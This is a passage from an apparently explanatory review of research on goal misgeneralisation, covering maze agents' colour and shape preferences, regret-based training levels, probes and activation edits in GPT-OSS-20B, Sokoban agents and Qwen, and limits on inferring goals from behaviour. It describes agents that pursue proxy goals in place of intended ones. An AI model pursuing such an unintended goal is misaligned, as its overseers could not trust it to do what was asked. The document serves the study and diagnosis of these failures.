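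Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used five-by-five mazes without dead ends. This cut training from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 unfamiliar levels.

The researchers measured preference as the share of runs in which an agent reached a given object first, and capability as the average length of a run, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. Plotting one against the other gives a version of the two-axis picture that Mikulik had proposed without giving a way to measure it. An agent heading for the yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible object first about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated 80%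 as a full preference.

Most of the 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in 2022. Several stayed competent but had no preference. When the researchers made the line green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. When the line was blue, some agents became less competent.

The explanation is that computers store images in red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either channel. On a plain black background, an agent that relies on the green channel would see a yellow gem but not a red line. It would then appear to prefer colour over shape only because it could not see the red line.

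To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56). The colour channel therefore explains much of the 2022 result, but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that shape had some influence on it.

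Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A tester who trained ten agents would have only about a 2% chance of including one like it. A diagnosis therefore applies only to the agent tested, even if others were trained by the same procedure.

### Separating choice from failure

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Young, tested 298 maze agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which differed in colour and shape. Some agents had trained on one goal and others on two in succession. For each pair, an agent had 100 runs of up to 200 steps, and each run ended with the first object, the second object or neither.

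The third outcome helps to separate preference from skill. Brown and Young gave each object a score V, as chess players have ratings, and gave "neither" a score of 0. Each outcome's share is then proportional to 10^(V/400). Two invented agents show how this works:

| Scores of objects A and B | A | B | Neither | A's share when either is reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 200 | 71% | 22% | 7% | 76% |
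| 0 and −200 | 43% | 14% | 43% | 76% |

Both agents prefer A to B equally strongly, but the second fails much more often. The difference between the scores gives the preference, and their overall level gives the chance of reaching either object. That level depends on what the agent wants as well as on its skill, because runs by an agent that wants neither object are also counted in the third column.

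If an agent's choices are coherent, a single score per object should predict choices that were not used to calculate the scores. For the 108 agents trained without a distractor object, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the calculation. Training had not required this consistency, because these agents had seen only one object at a time. This supports describing the agents as having preferences, but the study didn't compare the scores with a device model.

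Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of the 2022 finding. Brown and Young's agents saw each maze square as 16 by 16 pixels. In the largest of the 2022 mazes, which were 25 squares wide, a square was at most 2.6 pixels across, so the agent could hardly have seen an object's shape. But image size can't be the whole explanation, because colour also dominated in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, where the shapes were visible. The studies also used different networks and colours. Together, the results don't support a general rule that agents prefer colour.

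Agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until their sum reaches a target.

A simplified version, in which all features are equally easy to learn and the target is 1, shows the effect. An agent that trains on a red cross ends up with red at 0.5 and cross at 0.5. It then trains on a red ring. Red already contributes 0.5, so only 0.5 is missing, and the two features share it equally:

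| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

This agent would prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, although its most recent goal was a ring. Someone who knew only about the second stage of training would probably list the wrong candidate goals.

The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and some to be confused with each other. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Each agent was trained with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that the seed alone can change a preference.

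### Training on levels where the goals come apart

If goal misgeneralisation arises because two goals coincide in training, the obvious remedy is to add levels where they differ. This was harder in Maze I than the 2% result in CoinRun suggests. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Going to the corner first adds few steps when the cheese is always nearby, so training does little to discourage it.

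Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many distinguishing levels training needs. They rebuilt the tasks as simple gridworlds: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from none to all, with most settings between one in 100,000 and one in ten.

Ordinary training, which samples levels from a fixed mix, produced goal misgeneralisation in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the cheese-on-a-dish task, about 1% was enough to prevent it, even though the researchers had repeated the dish in six layers of the agent's input to make it conspicuous. The threshold therefore varies between tasks, and 2% is not a safe figure for other environments.

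Rare levels have little effect on training because they barely change the average return. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and the best return on any level is at most 1, an agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. The paper proves more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than the error ε that training tolerates, some policy passes training while pursuing the proxy perfectly, though training may not find it.

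The proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the highest regret. The corner-seeking agent has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere, so a search for high regret finds the rare levels that matter. In the ideal case, training minimises the agent's regret on the worst mix of levels:

minimise over π: max_Λ G^R(π; Λ),

where Λ is a mix of levels and G^R is the regret under the intended reward. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle reach zero regret everywhere. If training comes within ε of this minimum, the agent's regret on any mix of the available levels, including the mix it meets after training, is therefore at most ε.

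Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical methods. *Prioritised level replay* samples levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. *ACCEL* also creates new levels by making small edits to stored ones. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting position but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

In the corner task, every regret-based method avoided goal misgeneralisation when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret values avoided it in all three tasks at every nonzero share the researchers tried. When no training level was distinguishing, it could still succeed if its edits could create one.

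Exact regret requires knowing the best possible return on every level, which is rarely available outside small mazes. The practical estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved on that level instead. If the agent has never done well on a level, its estimated regret there is low, however badly it is playing. This happened in Keys and Chests, where high returns are hard to achieve by chance when chests are scarce. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than ordinary training.

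The method trains on any level with high regret, whether the agent went to the corner or got lost, so a tester still needs the agent's trajectories to tell which happened. It also assumes that designers can generate distinguishing levels and that the reward function is correct on them.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, studied the case where designers can run an agent on such levels but have no reward signal there. They trained an agent on Maze I for two thirds of its 75 million steps, then showed some of its runs to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. In 80% of queries, the model's response included the observation that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training.

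The researchers then ran the agent on mazes with randomly placed cheese, and the language model judged which run was better in each of about 1,800 pairs drawn from 158 runs. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used it in place of the game's reward for the rest of the agent's training, on the original levels. They compared the resulting agent with one trained on the game's reward throughout.

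The researchers measured capability by the reward on training levels and goal generalisation by the reward on random mazes. Every agent trained with the language model's feedback earned the maximum reward on the training levels. On random mazes, these agents earned more than the comparison agent for seven of the ten sizes of the cheese region, with the largest gain at size 4. These measures don't show how much of the remaining failure came from heading for the corner and how much from getting lost in unfamiliar mazes.

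The feedback made no difference with a region of size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute their successes to a penalty that the reward model had learned for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. That penalty would never have applied on the original levels with size 1.

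## A language model in grid worlds, with evidence from its internal states

The game agents learned their goals from rewards, but a language model can be given its goal in words. Anyone with access to the model's weights can also examine its *activations*, the numbers its network computes on the way to an answer. Arghal and colleagues studied both the moves and the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and a prompt to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It wrote out brief reasoning, named one move, and then received the updated grid.

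The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open boards to mazes with only one route between any two squares. The researchers used the low reasoning setting because the model otherwise failed to finish reasoning on large or dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens (word fragments). The results therefore show how the model performs with little reasoning, and it may be capable of more.

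### Three ways to score the moves

*Per-action accuracy* is the share of moves that begin a shortest route from the agent's current square. It averaged 97% on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It was 100% on open grids and 67% in the densest mazes.

Random moves are the baseline for these percentages. They would score about 50% on an open board, where two of the four moves usually lead closer to the goal, and 25% in a maze with a single route. Accuracy also has to be reported with the success rate, because an agent that repeatedly steps away from the goal and back makes the best move half the time but never arrives.

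The other two measures require an estimate of the model's policy. Arghal and colleagues estimated it by counting how often the model chose each move at each square over the ten runs. They did not use the probability the model assigns to its answer, because that probability is close to 1 once the model has finished reasoning. *Action entropy* is the entropy of the counted choices. If the model goes up eight times out of ten and right twice, the action entropy is 0.72 bits.

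The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how far the model's policy π is from the optimal policy π*. With m as the average of the two,

JSD = ½ Σₐ π(a) log₂(π(a)/m(a)) + ½ Σₐ π*(a) log₂(π*(a)/m(a)).

The divergence is 0 when the policies are identical and 1 when they never choose the same move. The optimal policy here splits its choices evenly among equally good moves, so the divergence measures fixed habits as well as mistakes. An agent that always goes right when up and right are equally good makes no mistakes, but its divergence is 0.31. That is higher than the 0.11 for an agent that chooses wrongly 20% of the time when only one move is best.

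As the grids became larger and denser, entropy and divergence rose and accuracy fell. Dense grids have fewer positions where several moves are equally good, so indifference between good moves can't explain the rise in entropy there. The pattern fits an agent that pursues the assigned goal with limited skill.

### Grids of equal difficulty

If the model responds to the goal and the walls, it should do equally well on a grid and on its mirror image. Arghal and colleagues reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (exchanging rows and columns) and swapped the start with the goal. All four changes preserve the size of the grid, the density of obstacles and the length of the shortest route.

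They compared the 300 pairs for each change with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether they tend to go in one direction. None of the differences was significant, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.95 for success rate and accuracy.

A non-significant result like this does not show that performance is the same. Suppose the success rate fell by 2 percentage points with a standard error of 2. The difference would not be significant, but the data would still be compatible with a fall of nearly 6 points. To show equivalence, a tester has to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Pairs that tie also contribute nothing to the test. The published p-values and effect sizes suggest that fewer than half of the pairs differed in success rate, probably because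 the model solved the easy grids every time in both versions.

Comparing average success on the original and reflected grids can also miss a directional bias if the original grids place the goal in every direction equally often, as randomly generated grids would. Suppose a model always succeeds when the goal is to the right but only 80% of the time when it is to the left. Reflection lowers its success rate by 20 points on half the grids and raises it by 20 points on the other half, so the average difference is zero no matter how many grids are tested. A tester could find the bias by sorting the grids by the direction of the goal before comparing them.

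How hard a grid is for a language model also depends on its text format, not just its geometry. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same mazes in two text formats. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning step by step, solved 86% of 5 by 5 mazes when the text listed which squares were connected, but only 34% when it showed rows of symbols. Their models had to write out a whole route at once, so the figures aren't comparable with those for GPT-OSS-20B. But they do show that changing the format can make a model much less competent even when the maze, the goal and the route stay the same.

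Stronger models have since become much better at such tasks. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that, given pictures of mazes, GPT-5.5 solved 96%, GPT-5.4 91%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79% and Claude Opus 4.7 about 30%. GPT-5.5 depended heavily on reasoning, solving 15 mazes without it and 92 with a little. These tests measure skill. A model that nearly always succeeds makes few mistakes that could reveal a competing goal, so testers of stronger models need boards where two goals can be told apart even when the model makes no mistakes.

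### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues built one such board, along with two others that contain a key. On the first board with a key, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the model has to collect the key. It succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The model can therefore pursue an intermediate goal that serves the assigned one.

The second kind of board has a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Since 97.2% of all moves were optimal, these mistakes made up only about 2% of the total. Some mistakes would also go towards the key by chance. If the goal lies straight to the right and the key lies up and to the left, three moves are wrong and two of them lead towards the key, so an agent that erred at random would score 67%. The right baseline is the same measure on the same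 board without the key, but the paper doesn't report it.

The third kind of board has two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The paper describes 100 pairs of runs, but its percentages fit 98 or 49 pairs instead. If the model had no preference between the routes, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 0.1% with 98 runs and 2% with 49.

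But the model might have preferred that route anyway, for example because it tends to move right before it moves up. The control runs, on identical boards without the key, could settle this, but Arghal and colleagues don't report how often those runs took the matching route. They report only that the squares visited with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average, which is compatible with very different answers. To simplify, suppose that every run follows one of the two routes and that paired runs are independent. If the two routes share 30% of their squares, the control runs took the matching route about 53% of the time, and the key had a clear effect. If the routes share 20%, the control runs took it about 70% of the time, and the key had no effect.

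The key's effect on success is equally uncertain. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference of two runs out of 49 or four out of 98.

If the attraction is real, it could have at least three causes. The model may have a second goal of collecting keys. It may misunderstand the task and think it needs the key. Or it may have a habit of moving towards keys, learned from text about games, where keys usually matter. Arghal and colleagues suggest that such learned associations sometimes interfere with the assigned goal.

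Their prompt also makes a misunderstanding plausible. It explained that keys unlock doors and emphasized that the agent must pick up the key before opening a door, but it never said that a board might contain a key without a door.

Two further changes would help separate these explanations. If the prompt stated that there is no door and the key does nothing, an agent that had misunderstood the task should stop going for the key, but one with a second goal or a habit should not. If a wall then stood between the agent and the key, an agent with a second goal should go round it, while one with a simple habit should keep pushing towards the key or give up. Lengthening the detour would measure how much the key is worth to the agent, as in Amin and Singh's mazes.

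So far the evidence suggests at most a weak pull. The model reached the assigned goal in 98.9% of runs on the boards without a door, so this isn't goal misgeneralisation.

### Reading a map from the activations

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the position of the goal, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that property. Arghal and colleagues took activations from three layers of GPT-OSS-20B, just before it began to reason and just after it finished. Each probe took the activations and the coordinates of one square, and labeled that square as agent, goal, wall or open. Repeating this for every square produces a map.

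A probe with one hidden layer labelled about 70% of squares correctly at every grid size. It usually labelled the true goal square as "goal", but also gave that label to several nearby squares. On 11 by 11 grids, it found the goal 83% of the time, but only 15% of the squares it labelled "goal" were the goal, which implies five or six such labels per grid.

When the researchers kept only the most likely square for the agent and for the goal, accuracy fell from 83% for the agent and 80% for the goal on the smallest grids to 40% and 20% on the largest, according to the conference poster by Arghal and colleagues. Even on the largest grids, the estimates were on average less than two steps from the true position.

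They conclude that the model represents a coarse map, but some of the coarseness may come from the probe. They trained the probe on equal numbers of each kind of square, although a real grid has only one goal, so it labels too many squares "goal".

The conclusion that the model encodes the map non-linearly is also doubtful. It rests on a linear probe that labelled only 20% to 39% of squares correctly. That probe adds separate contributions from the activations and the coordinates, so it can't detect whether a square's coordinates match a goal position stored in the activations. It would fail even if the model stored that position in the simplest possible form.

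To recover planned moves, the researchers trained a separate decoder. It predicted the next ten moves all at once, so it could not use earlier predictions to make later ones look coherent. The table compares the results before and after reasoning. The first four rows appear to be for 11 by 11 grids, and the others cover all sizes.

| What the probes recover | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
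| Squares labelled correctly | 75% | 60% |
| Agent's square labelled "agent" | 85% | 55% |
| Goal square labelled "goal" | 83% | 56% |
| "Goal" labels that are correct | 15% | 4% |
| Average error in distance to the goal | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

After the model reasons, the map is harder to recover from its internal states and the next move is easier to recover. We would expect this if the model uses the grid to choose a move and then keeps mainly the choice.

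The evidence for longer plans is weaker. Using the model's internal states from before it reasoned, the decoder predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Independent random guesses would succeed 0.1% of the time, but routes contain many straight stretches, so guessing five moves in a straight line would do much better. If an agent continues in the same direction 70% of the time, such a guess would succeed in 0.25 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 6% of cases, almost as often as the decoder.

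### Wrong on the real grid, right on the represented one

Testers can interpret an agent's mistakes in a new way if they have a map of what the model represents. Suppose the agent on the five-by-five board is at (3,4) and the marker is directly above it at (3,5), but the agent mistakenly moves right. If its internal map places the marker at (4,4), moving right is the best move on that map. In that case, the agent has the intended goal but has misjudged where the marker is.

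Arghal and colleagues checked every move against both the real grid and the decoded one. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded grid. They infer that many apparent failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The rest of their figures make this less convincing. Together, the published averages imply roughly the following division of all moves:

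| | Right on the decoded grid | Wrong on the decoded grid |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the real grid | 74% | 13% |
| Wrong on the real grid | 8% | 5% |

Moves that were right on only one of the two grids, the real one or the decoded one, were more often right on the real one. The decoded map therefore describes the model's behaviour less well than the real grid does, so it must lack information that the model uses. This is unsurprising, because the model can still refer to the text of the grid while it reasons, whereas the probe is given only the activations at the end of the prompt.

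Chance also accounts for some of the 58%. A randomly placed goal makes about half of all moves look right on an open board, and about a quarter in a maze. The share of mistakes that the decoded map explained also fell, from 88% on sparse grids to 37% in the densest mazes. Scoring the same mistakes against maps decoded from other grids would give a fair baseline.

When Arghal and colleagues also considered up to ten likely positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the real grid did. But if a move counts as right whenever it suits any of these positions, adding positions can only raise the share of moves counted as right, so the increase alone is not evidence of planning under uncertainty.

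The method could still improve a diagnosis. If the marker moves and an agent goes to the old cell, its trajectory alone may not show why. If a reliable decoded map still has the marker in the old cell, that would point to a capability failure, like that of the planner with the old map. A map with the marker in its new place would make a wrong goal a more likely explanation, although the agent might also represent the new position without using it.

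### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

A probe can show that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. One method is *activation patching*, which copies activations from a run on one grid into a run on another.

Arghal and colleagues tried this with pairs of 7 by 7 grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and no move was right for both. They patched one layer at a time in 456 runs, and the model's move never changed. Patching every layer at once changed it, but this is little evidence about the map, because replacing every layer at the grid's symbols is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer copies a decision the model has already made.

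The failure may be due to where they intervened. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that patching middle layers did shift language models' answers in other spatial tasks, although the representations there were fragile and specific to each task.

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a harder setting, a 5 by 5 grid where it could see only the four adjacent squares and had to remember the rest. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking had retraced its steps needlessly when Arghal and colleagues gave it partial views. Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from what the model had seen so far, how long the remaining route would be after each possible move. In 37.5% of states, the model chose a worse move even though the probe ranked the moves correctly. The opposite happened in only 0.1%.

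The probe was trained on the correct answers, so it may have computed a ranking that the model itself never computes. But the probe was linear, which limits what it could compute, and it also did well where the agent had to take a detour and straight-line distance was misleading.

Changing the activations along the probe's direction had little effect on the model's choices. Luo and colleagues then learned a different edit from pairs of boards that differed in one blocked square. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 14% to 30% on 100 maps, and GPT-OSS-20B's from 58% to 64%. The second gain is small enough to be chance, and some of the improvement may come from a rule that replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's preferred move.

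These results add a possible cause to consider when diagnosing an agent's failure. The agent may have the intended goal and enough information to reach it, but still choose badly. A tester who found the right map in its activations would then be mistaken to conclude that it must have the wrong goal.

### Changing the plans of Sokoban players

The clearest evidence that a network uses an internal plan comes from smaller agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planner, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction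 in which the agent would next push a box off it.

They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. The researchers changed the agent's activations so that they represented the squares on the short route as never visited and the first square of the long route as the next step. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. In levels where it had to push a box along the longer route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

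The researchers counted a trial as successful only if the agent solved the level, so in every successful trial the agent still put the boxes on their targets. The edits changed its plan but not its goal. They show that the agent acts on its plan, but not where it represents the goal or whether one could change that goal.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on harder levels, with several kinds of probe, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The table gives each probe's F1 score, which combines the share of cases it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The last column shows how often an edit produced at least one of the intended changes in behaviour.

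| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 13.2% |

The probes for the next box and the agent's direction predicted behaviour fairly well, but editing the corresponding internal representations rarely changed that behaviour. The next box is the closest of the four probed features to a short-term goal, and editing it had the least effect.

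This seems to conflict with the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved by editing the agent's own route. A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), offers an explanation. The agent's planned steps matter only while it isn't pushing a box, because otherwise the plan for the box determines its moves. In the levels with a long and a short walking route, the agent was just walking, so its planned steps mattered. Whether an edit works can therefore depend on the situation, and one failed edit doesn't prove that the network never uses the information.

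The later study also located the plan without probes, by finding 59 channels in the network's memory that store future moves directly. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 plan channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

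### Redirecting a larger language model

Language models are harder to edit in this way, but a later experiment succeeded with a different task. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write programs in several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its longest words. They looked for the next step in the outputs of the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier text to the current position.

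The combined output of 122 heads identified the next step. A description generated from this output three tokens before the model began to write the next step matched that step in more than 90% of cases. Transplanting the same output into a program in another language made the model carry out the same step about 87% of the time, with different code. The information therefore affects what the model does and isn't tied to one sequence of words.

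Blocking those 122 heads from reading the task left the model's performance largely intact, but blocking a wider set of 250 reduced it sharply. Other heads can evidently carry the same information, which may be one reason Arghal and colleagues' single-layer patches had no effect.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that the model repeatedly reads the instructions and compares them with the code written so far, rather than just forming a goal once and carrying it forward. When the researchers made the 250 heads read a different set of instructions partway through, the model switched to the other task's next step about 94% of the time.

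The prompt contained every step in these main experiments, so they show how a model keeps to an assigned goal. If the model had learned a goal in training, such as collecting keys, there would be no instructions to swap, and a tester would first have to find where the model stores the goal.

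## How far behaviour can identify a goal

A tester who can't find a goal inside a network has to infer it from the agent's behaviour. A standing objection is that such inferences are worthless, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

The proof is a short construction. Given any policy π, define a reward function that pays the agent for following it:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

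An agent that always takes the action with the highest R_π reproduces π exactly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses this function to show how little a policy reveals about the preferences behind it. On the five-by-five board, even the lookup table that pushes against the new wall at (2,1) is optimal under its own R_π. Every policy is also optimal under a reward of zero everywhere.

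The construction is sound, so saying that an agent maximises something is uninformative. If the tester limits what can count as a goal, a more specific claim can be informative, such as that the agent is trying to reach the marker.

A natural limit is to allow rewards for outcomes but not for actions. Suppose an agent paces forever between two neighbouring squares, although it could stand still. If rewards depend only on the square it occupies, either one square has a higher reward and staying there is better, or both have the same reward and staying is just as good. No such reward makes pacing the only best policy, so the limit does exclude some behaviour. But if the description of a state includes the agent's past moves, every action is recorded in the outcome and the objection returns. The tester still has to decide what counts as an outcome, as with MacDermott and colleagues' target variables.

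Another reply is to penalise complicated goals. This rules out an R_π that copies disorderly behaviour, but not one that copies an orderly agent. Written as a table of the rewarded move in each square, R_π takes about 58 bits on a board with 25 squares and five actions, while naming one target square takes about 5. On a board of 100 by 100 squares, the figures are about 23,000 and 13. The code for a route planner is equally long on both boards, so on the large one a target square plus a planner is a far shorter description than the table. But if the agent really does head for a square, R_π can also be written as a short program that rewards whatever move a planner heading for that square would make.

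For a tester, the most useful requirement is that a proposed goal predict what the agent will do on a new board. An R_π built from the training runs rewards going right four times and up twice, so it predicts the same six moves after the marker is moved to (3,5). If the agent turns towards the marker instead, R_π was not its goal. Someone could write a new R_π after every board, but it would never predict anything, just as a lectern's supposed desire to stay put predicts nothing. Prediction also can't settle a choice between explanations that agree on every board.

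### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann study human preferences, which an AI system might try to infer from what people do, but their theorem covers any deterministic policy. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. The pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that, paired with that reward function, explains the policy. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

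Take the marker planner on the board with the marker at (3,5). It arrives on the sixth move, which is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 with a discount factor of 0.9. At least three pairs explain its moves:

| Planner | Reward for reaching the marker | Return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | +1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 | −0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

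The minimiser of −R has the goal of avoiding the marker but makes the worst possible choice for that goal at every step, so it reaches the marker as fast as possible. The fixed rule has no goal. Observing more boards doesn't help, because the three pairs can produce the same behaviour on all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing.

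The same ambiguity makes it hard to diagnose a failing agent. Suppose an agent always goes to the old cell when the marker moves. It may be a competent planner with a reward for the old cell, which would be goal misgeneralisation. Or it may have a reward for the marker but always plan its route as if the marker were still at (5,3), which would be a capability failure. The moves would be identical on every board. Most methods for scoring trajectories avoid this problem by assuming that agents err at random, so they treat a planner's fixed, systematic error as a preference.

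Acting on a mistaken split can lead to high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that every policy risks at least half of the worst possible regret when the agent choosing it knows nothing about the true reward. Suppose an assistant must open one of two doors for a person, with a reward of +1 behind one and −1 behind the other. The worst possible regret is 2, and tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1. If the assistant favours one door, its expected regret rises above 1 when that door hides the −1.

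### Why simplicity doesn't settle the split

One might expect the simplest pair to be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and argue as follows:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that explains π.
2. Add the instruction "apply the planner to the reward", and the program produces π itself.
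3. Add another short instruction, and it produces the fixed rule with zero reward, or a maximiser of R_π, or a minimiser of −R_π.

In an ordinary programming language, each added instruction is short, so these degenerate pairs are never much longer than the shortest pair. Simplicity can't determine the sign of the reward either, because "pick the smallest" takes no more code than "pick the largest".

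They also argue, without proof, that any sensible account of a real person is considerably longer than the degenerate pairs. It would have to quantify every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate pairs.

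That part of the argument is weaker for a small trained agent. "Find a shortest route to the marker" is already a short description, so the sensible pair may be about as simple as the degenerate ones. The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single character, and researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a reasonable language. Small differences in length can matter, too. Orseau and colleagues use weights of 2^−ℓ, so ten extra bits change the odds by a factor of about 1,000.

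Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation can supply. People often agree about other people's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### What interventions add

The theorem applies to an observer who has only the policy, but a software tester usually has more than that. A planner is a function from rewards to policies, and watching an agent shows the planner's output for only one reward. If the agent stores its reward model separately, as PlaNet does, the tester can replace that model with one that gives +1 for the old cell. A maximiser will then go to the old cell, a minimiser will avoid it, and an agent following a fixed rule will behave as before. The tester can also read the planning code to see whether it picks the actions with the highest predicted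 reward.

The agent that keeps going to the old cell may have a faulty planner or a wrong goal. Correcting its information, retraining it briefly, changing its prompt or examining its activations can help to show which. These tests still need an assumption, that the intervention changed the planner and left the reward alone. But this assumption is about how a particular system works, and engineers can often check it.

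Some of the ambiguity matters only for certain purposes. A tester who only wants to predict where the agent will go can treat a maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R as the same, as long as nobody changes the reward. But the sign matters to someone who wants to give the agent what it wants, as an AI system serving a person does.

### What an observer can recover by choosing environments

If the observer assumes that the agent is a perfect maximiser, only the reward is unknown. Amin and Singh divide the remaining ambiguity into two kinds. One, *representational unidentifiability*, arises when no environment can distinguish two reward functions. For instance, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) express the same incentives in different units, and the observer can rescale rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. No experiment can rule out a reward of zero everywhere either,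 because an indifferent agent may happen to act as if it had any other goal. Amin and Singh therefore don't require the observer to recognise such an agent.

*Experimental unidentifiability* means that the environments tried so far don't separate two goals but another one would. An observer who can choose any transitions between states can eliminate it. On a board with 25 squares, the procedure would run roughly like this:

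1. Pair up the squares, and let the agent choose in each pair between staying and switching to the other square. One environment tests twelve pairs at once, so five rounds find the best square and five more find the worst.
2. On every other square, let the agent choose between staying and a lottery that sends it permanently to the best or the worst square. If it is indifferent when the chance of the best square is 30%, its own square is worth 0.3.
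3. Adjust the odds and repeat. Seven rounds of halving the possible range fix every value to within 0.01.

That makes about 17 environments. The number grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

The conditions are strict. The agent must act optimally in every new environment, which requires knowing the new transitions. Its reward must depend only on the state and never change. The observer must see the agent's choice in every state. Ordinary mazes also cannot offer a lottery between two distant squares. With a limited set of mazes, an observer can learn only what all of them together reveal.

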